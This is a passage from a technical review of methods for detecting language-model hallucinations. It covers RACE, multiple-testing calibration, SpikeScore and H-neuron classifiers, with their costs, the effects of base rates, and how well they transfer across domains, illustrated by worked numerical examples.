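- Answer uncertainty measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. It uses SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also takes account of how similar the answers within each group are.
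- Reasoning consistency compares each step of the main trace with the sampled traces. A natural language inference model estimates the probability of a contradiction, and steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
- Reasoning–answer alignment measures how uncertain the 8-billion-parameter model is about the sampled answers after reading the main trace.
- Internal coherence is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the shortened one. If a trace mentions ten entities and the short version keeps four, the score is 0.6.

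Suppose the main trace has two steps with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their average probabilities of contradiction are 0.8 and 0.1. The reasoning consistency score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

RACE adds the four scores with equal weights, but they don't have equal influence because the first and third are based on entropy and can exceed 1, while the other two can't.

RACE measures answer uncertainty with SINdex, so comparing RACE with SINdex shows how much the three reasoning checks add. Across seven reasoning models and four general question-answering datasets, the checks raised the AUROC by an average of 0.036, with a largest gain of 0.071. Wang and colleagues write that RACE consistently beat the baselines on reasoning models, and it did in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception was the model QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.792 for SINdex and 0.803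 for semantic entropy.

### Which of RACE's signals matter

Wang and colleagues tested each of the four signals alone and then removed each one in turn. With all four signals, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.776 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and 0.797 for its 14-billion-parameter model.

| Signal | 7B, alone | 7B, without it | 14B, alone | 14B, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer uncertainty | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.762 | 0.795 |
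| Reasoning consistency | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.798 | 0.764 |
| Reasoning–answer alignment | 0.688 | 0.773 | 0.673 | 0.795 |
| Internal coherence | 0.511 | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.795 |

For the smaller model, removing either answer uncertainty or reasoning consistency lowers the score by more than 0.02. For the larger model, reasoning consistency alone does as well as all four signals together. Internal coherence performs close to chance on its own and adds at most 0.003 in these two cases.

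An earlier version of the paper reports a test that bears more directly on added checks. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) added the three reasoning checks to SINdex, to SelfCheckGPT and to a detector based on the similarity of the sampled answers, called SEU. They used HotpotQA and five reasoning models. The results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were:

| Base detector | Base alone | Reasoning checks alone | Together |
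|---|---|---|---|
| SINdex | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| SEU | 0.747 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.761 |

SelfCheckGPT appears to gain the most from the added reasoning checks, with a rise of 0.069. But the checks alone did almost as well, so SelfCheckGPT contributed only 0.007 to the combination. Over all 15 pairs of detector and model, the combination beat the base detector by about 0.05 on average, but the better of its two parts by only about 0.01. An operator who already runs SelfCheckGPT would get the larger gain, but the smaller one is more relevant to someone choosing a system from scratch, because most of the improvement comes from replacing a weak detector with a stronger one.

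Adding a poor check can make a detector much worse. The earlier paper also added a comparison of the full, unshortened traces to SINdex. On SQuAD, with a Qwen model told to think step by step, this lowered the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.529. The full-trace comparison alone was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498, but it influenced the sum enough to obscure the useful SINdex score.

Better weights can limit such damage, but finding them requires labelled answers. When Wang and colleagues tuned RACE's weights on a fifth of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.045 in four trials. The best weights differed each time, so weights tuned for one model or dataset may not suit another.

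Like the detectors it extends, RACE can miss a repeated error if the model also repeats the reasoning behind it. RACE also needs the reasoning trace, so it can't check the reasoning of a model whose provider hides the trace.

### Combining scores without multiplying false alarms

Flagging an answer whenever any score is high becomes risky as the number of scores grows. If five independent scores each wrongly flag 10 per cent of correct answers, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent. Statisticians have the same problem when they run many tests on one set of data. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt one of their solutions:

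1. Collect a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly, 1,000 by default, and calculate every score for each one.
2. Calculate the same scores for a new question.
3. Convert each score to a p-value, roughly the share of calibration questions with a score at least as high. The exact formula is (1 + number of such questions) / (1 + size of the calibration set).
4. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each one with its own threshold. Flag the question if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

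The first threshold is the strictest. With K scores and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold for the j-th smallest p-value is

(α / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × (j / K)

The full method lowers the thresholds slightly to allow for the limited size of the calibration set. For five scores and a target of 10 per cent, the thresholds are 0.0088, 0.0175, 0.0263, 0.0350 and 0.0438. Suppose the p-values for a question are 0.010, 0.015, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. The smallest is above the first threshold, 0.0088, so it isn't enough by itself to trigger a flag. The second smallest is below the second threshold, 0.0175, so the method flags the question on the strength of two fairly unusual scores.

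The method aims to limit the share of correctly answered questions that it flags. It doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model answers incorrectly.

The guarantee holds with high probability, and only if the calibration set is large enough and its questions resemble the ones users ask. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) acknowledge that 1,000 questions are too few for a strong guarantee. In their experiments, they adjusted the thresholds until the false-alarm rate met the 10 per cent target, so those results don't test whether the theory alone would have kept the rate down.

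### Results of the multiple-testing method

Li and colleagues combined semantic entropy, several of its variants and other measures of how much 20 sampled answers differ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of hallucinations caught at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent was:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best single score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.9% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 37.1% | 72.1% | 74.2% |
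| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The method improves greatly on semantic entropy, but a better single score provides most of the same gain. The strongest argument for the method is that the best single score differs between datasets, so an operator may not know in advance which one to use. Averaged over all the models and datasets tested, the method's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for averaging the scores or taking a majority vote.

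Weak scores can still reduce the combination's performance. On CoQA with the newer model Qwen3-4B, two of the single scores beat the combination. Li and colleagues explain that long answers nearly always differ somewhat in meaning, so scores that only count groups of equivalent answers become less informative.

This study's definition of a hallucination also favours detectors that compare samples. In most of the tests, a question counted as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers overlapped enough with the reference answer. A question that the model answered correctly 15 times out of 20 therefore counted as hallucinated. The scores then measured disagreement among the same 20 answers, so some of the high AUROCs may reflect detection of unstable answers rather than false ones.

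All the scores that Li and colleagues combined depend on variation among samples. The method can accept other kinds of score, including the result of a logic check or a lookup, but they didn't test any. A flag from a yes-or-no check would not always be enough by itself to flag an answer. The check in the invented example wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct answers, so its flag would have a p-value of about 0.021. If the check is combined with one detector, the first threshold is 0.033, so its flag is enough. With five scores, the first threshold is 0.0088, and the check's flag would affect the result only if other scores were also unusually high.

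### What each method costs

The three methods put their costs in different places:

| Method | Work for each answer in use | Labelled data | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaaB | No extra model calls | About 2,300 to 7,400 training answers per dataset, for Llama 3.1 8B | Internal signals |
| RACE | Five more answers, and an 8-billion-parameter model to shorten six traces | None, unless the operator tunes the weights | Reasoning traces |
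| Multiple testing | 20 sampled answers | 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly | Sampled answers, and word probabilities for some scores |

LaaB takes the least compute to run. The answer detector takes less than 0.04 milliseconds per answer once it has the internal signals. During training, the model has to judge each of its answers once, but nobody has to label these verdicts, because each answer's label determines whether the verdict was right. SAPLMA and the other base detectors already need those answer labels. The main restriction is that LaaB requires access to the model's internal signals.

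Wang and colleagues timed RACE and SINdex on 100 questions, using one graphics processor. A plain answer took 30.9 seconds on average, SINdex took 43.3 and RACE took 46.2. RACE's reasoning checks therefore add about 3 seconds for an operator who already runs SINdex. These times are low because the processor generated all six answers in parallel. A customer who pays for each word of output would pay roughly six times the price of a single answer, plus the cost of the checks.

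The multiple-testing method adds almost no computation to the scores it combines, but those scores need 20 samples. Its calibration set also has to consist of questions that the model answers reliably. In the 2025 experiments, only 2,500 to 3,700 questions qualified from datasets of 7,983 and 9,960, so an operator might have to check the model's answers to 2,000 to 4,000 questions against references to find 1,000 for calibration.

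## Do the checks still work in a different domain?

Some parts of a check carry over to a new field more easily than others. An instruction such as "deny the answer and ask again" can stay the same in medicine and in law, but a knowledge graph of drugs doesn't contain the facts needed to check a lease. A threshold or a trained classifier will give a result in any field, but the result may be poor in a field it wasn't fitted to. Few researchers have tested an added check in a second field, so most of the evidence comes from base detectors.

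### Which parts have to change

A check can have up to four parts:

| Part | Example | What a new field requires |
|---|---|---|
| Form | MetaQA's reworded and denied versions of an answer | Often nothing |
| Content | FAITH's graph of medical concepts | A different graph, register or set of rules |
| Threshold | MetaQA's rule of flagging scores of at least 0.5 | Labelled answers, to choose the threshold again |
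| Trained classifier | SAPLMA's network for hidden states | Labelled answers, to train the network again |

A check's form is usually the easiest part to move to a new domain, though Uceda-Sosa and colleagues needed new question wordings for each domain. Its content takes much more work to move. AWS's ARc uses the same translation and proof steps for every document, but each new policy needs its own rules, and people spent several hours correcting the rules for a single refund policy.

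Some checks avoid this by creating their content for each question. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* describes a verifier for mathematics problems in which a language model reads only the problem and writes a short program that tests any proposed answer. This model comes from a different family than the one that wrote the answer. On 498 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the strictest version accepted 171 answers, all of them correct, and left the other two-thirds unverified. The same method might work in accounting or physics, where a calculation can often confirm an answer, but not for questions such as what a court decided, which no calculation can establish.

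A detector that combines several scores may also need new weights in a new domain, because the best weights can change, as they did for RACE. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* describes an ensemble with weights tuned on graded answers, which had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of 24 comparisons. Using such an ensemble in a new field may require grading answers there too.

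### New questions, new datasets and new domains

Suppose a team trains a hidden-state classifier on TriviaQA questions. The easiest test uses TriviaQA questions held back from training. A harder one uses another general-knowledge dataset, such as NQ-Open. The hardest uses questions from another field, such as drug interactions. Papers describe success on any of these tests as generalisation, although only the last involves a new domain.

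LaaB's results on left-out datasets are of the second kind. MetaQA reports scores by question category and Drowzee by domain, which allows comparison between subjects, but only within one dataset or one way of generating questions. *HalluClean* (2025) applies one framework, without training examples, to question answering, dialogue, summaries, mathematical word problems and self-contradictions, which differ mainly in task rather than subject.

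The domain names are also imprecise. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) uses ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, to represent commonsense, while *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) uses it to represent science. The "scientific" domain in *HalluScan* is TruthfulQA, which also has questions about law and sociology.

### From biographies to mathematics

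Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT mostly on biographies and suggested trying other subjects, such as places and objects. In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) chose a more distant subject, mathematics. They tested their detector on the same kind of biographies and on answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary school students. This is the most direct test of whether such checks work in another domain.

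The detector, called SelfCheck-Eval in a later version of the paper, has three modules: the Symbolic Agent, the Specialized Detection Agent and the Contextual Consistency Agent. It uses no outside database, so the experiment tests the form of a check rather than its content.

On the AIME answers, the Symbolic Agent scored 87.24 at finding errors, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The number looks respectable, and it almost matches the best score from GPT-3's word probabilities in Manakul and colleagues' biography tests. But 861 of the 998 AIME answers were wrong, so random flags would have scored about 86.3. The last column below divides each detector's lead over random flags by the largest possible lead:

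| Test | Score | Random flags | Share of the possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's word probabilities, biographies | 87.5 | 73.0 | 54% |
| Symbolic Agent, AIME answers | 87.24 | 86.3 | 7% |

The table shows that nearly the same score can come from a fairly useful detector in one field and an almost useless one in another. Because the two detectors are different, it doesn't measure how much worse either one performs in a different field.

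Mathematics may also be harder for a consistency check because each step in a solution depends on earlier ones. A biography is mostly a list of separate facts, so a sentence about someone's birthplace can be compared with the same fact in another sample. Two correct mathematical solutions may share few steps if they use different methods, and two wrong ones may agree with each other after making the same early mistake.

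Liu, Bo and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, redesigned the self-consistency check to compare intermediate steps. They report improvements in theorem proving, symbolic transformation and numerical computation. All three tasks are mathematical, so the results support adapting a check to mathematics but don't show whether an unadapted check would work.

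### When hallucinations become rarer

A detector's flags can be much less reliable in a new field, even if the detector works exactly as well as before, because the base rate of hallucination can be different. The range of base rates is extreme in Cherif's study, where four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (SmolLM2, StableLM2 and two versions of Qwen 2.5) answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models hallucinated on 93 per cent of the scientific questions, 74 per cent of the open-domain questions (from Google searches) and 2.5 per cent of the commonsense questions.

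Take again the imaginary detector that catches 70 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of correct answers, and suppose that it does equally well in all three domains. For 2,000 answers in each, the results would be:

| | Scientific | Open-domain | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 1,860 | 1,480 | 50 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 1,302 | 1,036 | 35 |
| Correct answers flagged | 28 | 104 | 390 |
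| Precision | 98% | 91% | 8% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are correct | 17% | 48% | 99% |

The detector's AUROC would be the same at the scientific and commonsense rates. At the scientific rate, nearly every flagged answer is wrong, but so are five out of six unflagged answers. At the commonsense rate, an unflagged answer is almost certainly correct, but so are eleven of every twelve flagged answers.

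Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss most of the hallucinations. If the scores for correct and hallucinated answers are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold high enough that half of the flagged commonsense answers are hallucinations would catch only about 5 per cent of the hallucinations.

The base rate depends on the model as well as the field. GPT-4o hallucinated on about 18 per cent of TruthfulQA questions in the MetaQA study, compared with 93 per cent for Cherif's small models. The two studies labelled answers differently, which may explain part of the gap. At a base rate of 18 per cent, the imaginary detector's precision would be 43 per cent. A company that replaces its model may therefore need a new threshold even if its users keep asking the same questions.

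### Thresholds moved between domains

Cherif also tested what happens to a threshold directly. For each of six detectors, he chose the threshold with the best F1 in one domain and applied it in all three. The detectors were a comparison of sampled answers, the model's rating of its own answer, semantic entropy, a judge model, a natural language inference model and a method that retrieves evidence. With hallucinations as the positive class, the average F1 scores were:

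| Threshold chosen on | Tested on commonsense | Tested on open-domain | Tested on scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The F1 scores are only weak evidence that thresholds transfer well between the open-domain and scientific questions. Most answers in both sets are wrong, so almost any detector that flags most answers gets a high F1. Flagging every answer would score 0.85 on the open-domain questions, 0.96 on the scientific ones and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. The average detector scored lower than this on the open-domain and scientific questions, even with a threshold chosen in the same domain. This is odd, because a threshold low enough to flag everything is normally one of the options.

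Cherif attributes the pattern more to base rates than to the detectors, which fits these figures, and recommends choosing a separate threshold for each domain. The commonsense results can't support much more than that, since they rest on five hallucinations, all from SmolLM2.

### Scores that point the wrong way

The direction of a score can also change between domains. Three of the six detectors tended to give correct answers the higher hallucination scores, so Cherif reversed their scores before calculating the results. For semantic entropy, the reversal raised the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70 on the commonsense questions but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.45, which is worse than chance, on the scientific ones. Five commonsense hallucinations are too few to establish a real difference, but an operator should check whether higher scores indicate hallucinations before relying on a detector in a new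 field.

The evidence-retrieval method is the closest of the six to a domain knowledge probe. It searches for passages about each claim in an answer and uses an inference model to test whether they support it. It used Wikipedia for the scientific questions and Google Search for the open-domain ones. It gave nearly every answer a hallucination score of about 0.94, whether the answer was right or wrong, which suggests it rarely found a passage that supported anything. On both the scientific and open-domain questions, its scores beat chance only when reversed. Supplying a source for each domain wasn't enough to make the check work, although a better search might have changed the result.

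After the reversal, this method had an AUROC of 0.62 on the scientific questions and 0.61 on the open-domain ones, but only 0.454 when Cherif pooled all 600 answers. The pooled figure is lower because it depends mostly on comparisons between answers from different domains. At the reported rates, the 600 answers include 339 hallucinations and 261 correct answers, which form 88,479 pairs. Of those, 11,275 (13 per cent) match two answers from the same domain. In most of the rest, the hallucination is from the scientific or open-domain set and the correct answer is from the commonsense set. A detector can do well on such pairs by giving higher scores to harder datasets, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within any dataset.

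Cherif recommends using the model's rating of its own answer as the default detector, but this recommendation has the same problem. The self-rating has the highest pooled AUROC, 0.688, but scores only 0.555 on the open-domain questions, little better than chance. Comparing sampled answers scored 0.64 on those questions.

### Do hallucination neurons transfer?

Vaddi and Vaddi ran a more thorough transfer test on a base detector. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers could predict whether it would hallucinate. They used trivia questions to identify these neurons, which they called "H-neurons". Vaddi and Vaddi asked whether H-neurons found in one domain also worked in others.

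They used six datasets:

| Domain | Dataset | Task |
|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | Choose the correct holding of a court case |
| Financial | FinancialPhraseBank | Classify the sentiment of a financial statement |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Choose the answer to a school science question |
| Moral | ETHICS | Judge whether an action is acceptable |
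| Code | Devign | Decide whether code has a security flaw |

They counted any answer that didn't match the reference as a hallucination. This is broader than the usual definition, since it includes misjudging the tone of a financial statement or disagreeing with a dataset's label on a moral question.

Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each dataset: Qwen 2.5 3B, Nemotron Mini 4B, Phi-3.5 mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, the researchers calculated every neuron's contribution as

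contribution = (the neuron's activation) × (the length of its output weight vector)

A neuron therefore counts for more if it is strongly active and has a large effect on the next stage of the model. For each model and domain, the researchers then trained a logistic regression on these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The neurons that keep a weight are the H-neurons for that domain. Finally, they tested every classifier in all six domains. The AUROCs, averaged over the five models, were:

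| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

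The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains were the same and 0.563 when they differed. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, it makes more sense to measure the loss from there. The lead over chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78 per cent. Vaddi and Vaddi measure from zero and report a loss of about 28 per cent. All five models showed a large gap, from 0.160 for Llama to 0.294 for Phi. The weak code dataset does not explain the gap, since the averages without it are 0.823 and 0.590.

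### Why the classifiers failed

Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations. The model may store knowledge about each domain in different neurons, so failing to recall a legal precedent involves different neurons from failing to recall a date. It may reason differently in each domain and go wrong in different places. Or its confidence may be miscalibrated differently in each domain, in which case the classifiers detect misplaced confidence instead of hallucination.

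They prefer the first two, partly because some transferred classifiers did much worse than chance. With Nemotron, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. They argue that independent calibration errors would be less likely to produce such a reversal. But the average for that pair of domains across all five models was 0.508, so the other four averaged about 0.58. A conflict between code and moral judgment should presumably appear in more than one model. Some tests were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

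Vaddi and Vaddi also argue that the legal and science classifiers partly worked on each other's questions, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. With Mistral, the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to the results within a domain. They suggest this is because both fields depend on structured logical reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that CaseHOLD and ARC-Challenge are both multiple-choice tests, and the classifiers may have learned what a wrong choice looks like in that format.

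Format could account for much of the wider failure too, because nearly every change of domain in the study was also a change of task. Vaddi and Vaddi reply that they measured neurons inside the model, so the differences can't come only from the evaluation. But choosing an option and recalling a name would probably involve different neurons even if both questions were about law. The selection of neurons is also sensitive to changes other than domain. When they asked Phi to reason step by step about the same trivia questions, the number of selected neurons rose from 71 to 171. Retraining a classifier on the same data with a different random seed also changed the selection, with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.467 between the sets. Testing legal, medical and financial questions in a single format would help separate the effect of domain from that of format.

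The researchers also switched off the H-neurons in three models, but this changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. H-neurons therefore seem to be signs of hallucination rather than causes, at least in such small numbers. This also weakens the paper's warning that suppressing the wrong neurons could increase hallucinations in another domain, since suppressing H-neurons had almost no effect anywhere.

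A classifier that works in several fields may still be possible. Vaddi and Vaddi trained each of their classifiers on a single domain. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier improved greatly on story completion once its training data included that task. Training this way requires labelled answers from the new field, which an operator may not have.

### Follow-up questions as a way to improve transfer

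Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, tried to make a classifier transfer without new labels. They observed that a model that has given a false answer tends to contradict itself when a conversation about the answer continues. Their method, SpikeScore, trains SAPLMA on one dataset and then uses it as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The method asks 19 follow-up questions in the same conversation, and the model replies to each.
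3. SAPLMA scores the original answer and all the replies, which gives 20 scores between 0 and 1.
4. The method looks for the sharpest spike in the sequence.

The size of a spike is the second difference of the scores. If s₁, s₂, … s₂₀ are SAPLMA's scores,

SpikeScore = the largest value of |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

If three consecutive scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, their second difference is 0.2 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.3, so the spike has a size of 1.3. Scores that rise steadily, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, have a second difference of 0.

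The formula suggests one reason SpikeScore might transfer better than SAPLMA. If a new domain raises all of SAPLMA's scores by 0.3, a fixed threshold will flag too many answers, but the second differences used by SpikeScore don't change, because 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0. Taking second differences wouldn't help if the new domain widened the gaps between scores, or if SAPLMA could no longer recognise false replies at all.

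Deng and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on six datasets, training on one and testing on the other five. They report that SpikeScore transferred better than standard detectors and better than PRISM and ICR Probe, two methods designed to generalise. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers was more than twice that of correct answers, whichever dataset they used for training.

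A ratio of averages doesn't determine how well a score separates individual answers. Suppose the averages are 0.3 and 0.6 and the scores follow normal distributions. With standard deviations of 0.15 for correct answers and 0.20 for hallucinations, the AUROC would be 0.88. If both standard deviations were twice as large, it would be 0.73. Deng and colleagues found that the scores of hallucinated answers also varied more. They prove a lower limit on the separation that holds only if the averages and variances meet certain conditions. An operator can't confirm those conditions in a new field without labelled answers.

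The six datasets cover trivia, commonsense, reading comprehension, conversation and mathematics (two datasets). They span a wider range than LaaB's left-out datasets but don't include medicine, law or software. SpikeScore could also miss a false answer that the model defends the same way in all 19 replies, and it needs far more computation than SAPLMA alone.

Cross-Layer Attention Probing, another base detector, is also claimed to transfer better. It scores each token using activations from many layers together, while SAPLMA uses only one layer. Vaddi and Vaddi mention it but didn't test it, so their results don't show whether it would have avoided the drop they found.

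### What the base detectors imply for added checks

A lookup or a negation question may still work in a domain where a trained classifier fails. A search for a case name has no weights fitted to trivia questions, so its accuracy in a new field depends on the register and the name matching. But if the operator adds the search to a trained detector, the detector may still contribute almost nothing in the new field.

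SpikeScore is somewhat encouraging for consistency checks, because its signal comes from the model contradicting itself in conversation. But its spikes still depend on a trained classifier to score the replies, and Deng and colleagues did not test a version that looks for logical contradictions directly.

Base rates affect every kind of check, trained or not. They may even make an added check more valuable in a field where hallucinations are rare. Combine the imaginary detector with the earlier lookup, which catches 30 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct answers. If their errors are independent and 2.5 per cent of answers are hallucinated, the results are:

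| Rule | Hallucinations caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 70% | 8% |
| Lookup alone | 30% | 28% |
| Both must flag the answer | 21% | 57% |

Requiring the lookup to agree with the detector catches about four times as many hallucinations as raising the detector's threshold until half of its flags are right, and with higher precision. At the scientific hallucination rate of 93 per cent, the detector's precision is already 98 per cent, so requiring agreement would mainly miss hallucinations that the detector catches alone. These figures assume the lookup works equally well in both fields, which would have to be tested.

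There is little evidence about how the results would differ with the strongest models. Cherif's study, the H-neuron study and the SpikeScore study used models with at most 14 billion parameters, none of them a 2026 frontier model. Muhammed and colleagues published their test in February 2025, before any such model existed. A direct experiment would run one detector in two fields, with and without the same kind of added check, using the same model and question format throughout.

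Until someone does that, an operator has to measure performance with labelled answers from the new field, which is hardest where hallucinations are rare. If 93 per cent of answers are hallucinations, a sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains about 930 of them, enough to estimate a recall of 70 per cent to within about 3 points. If the rate is 2.5 per cent, the same sample contains about 25 hallucinations, and the margin of error is about 18 points.
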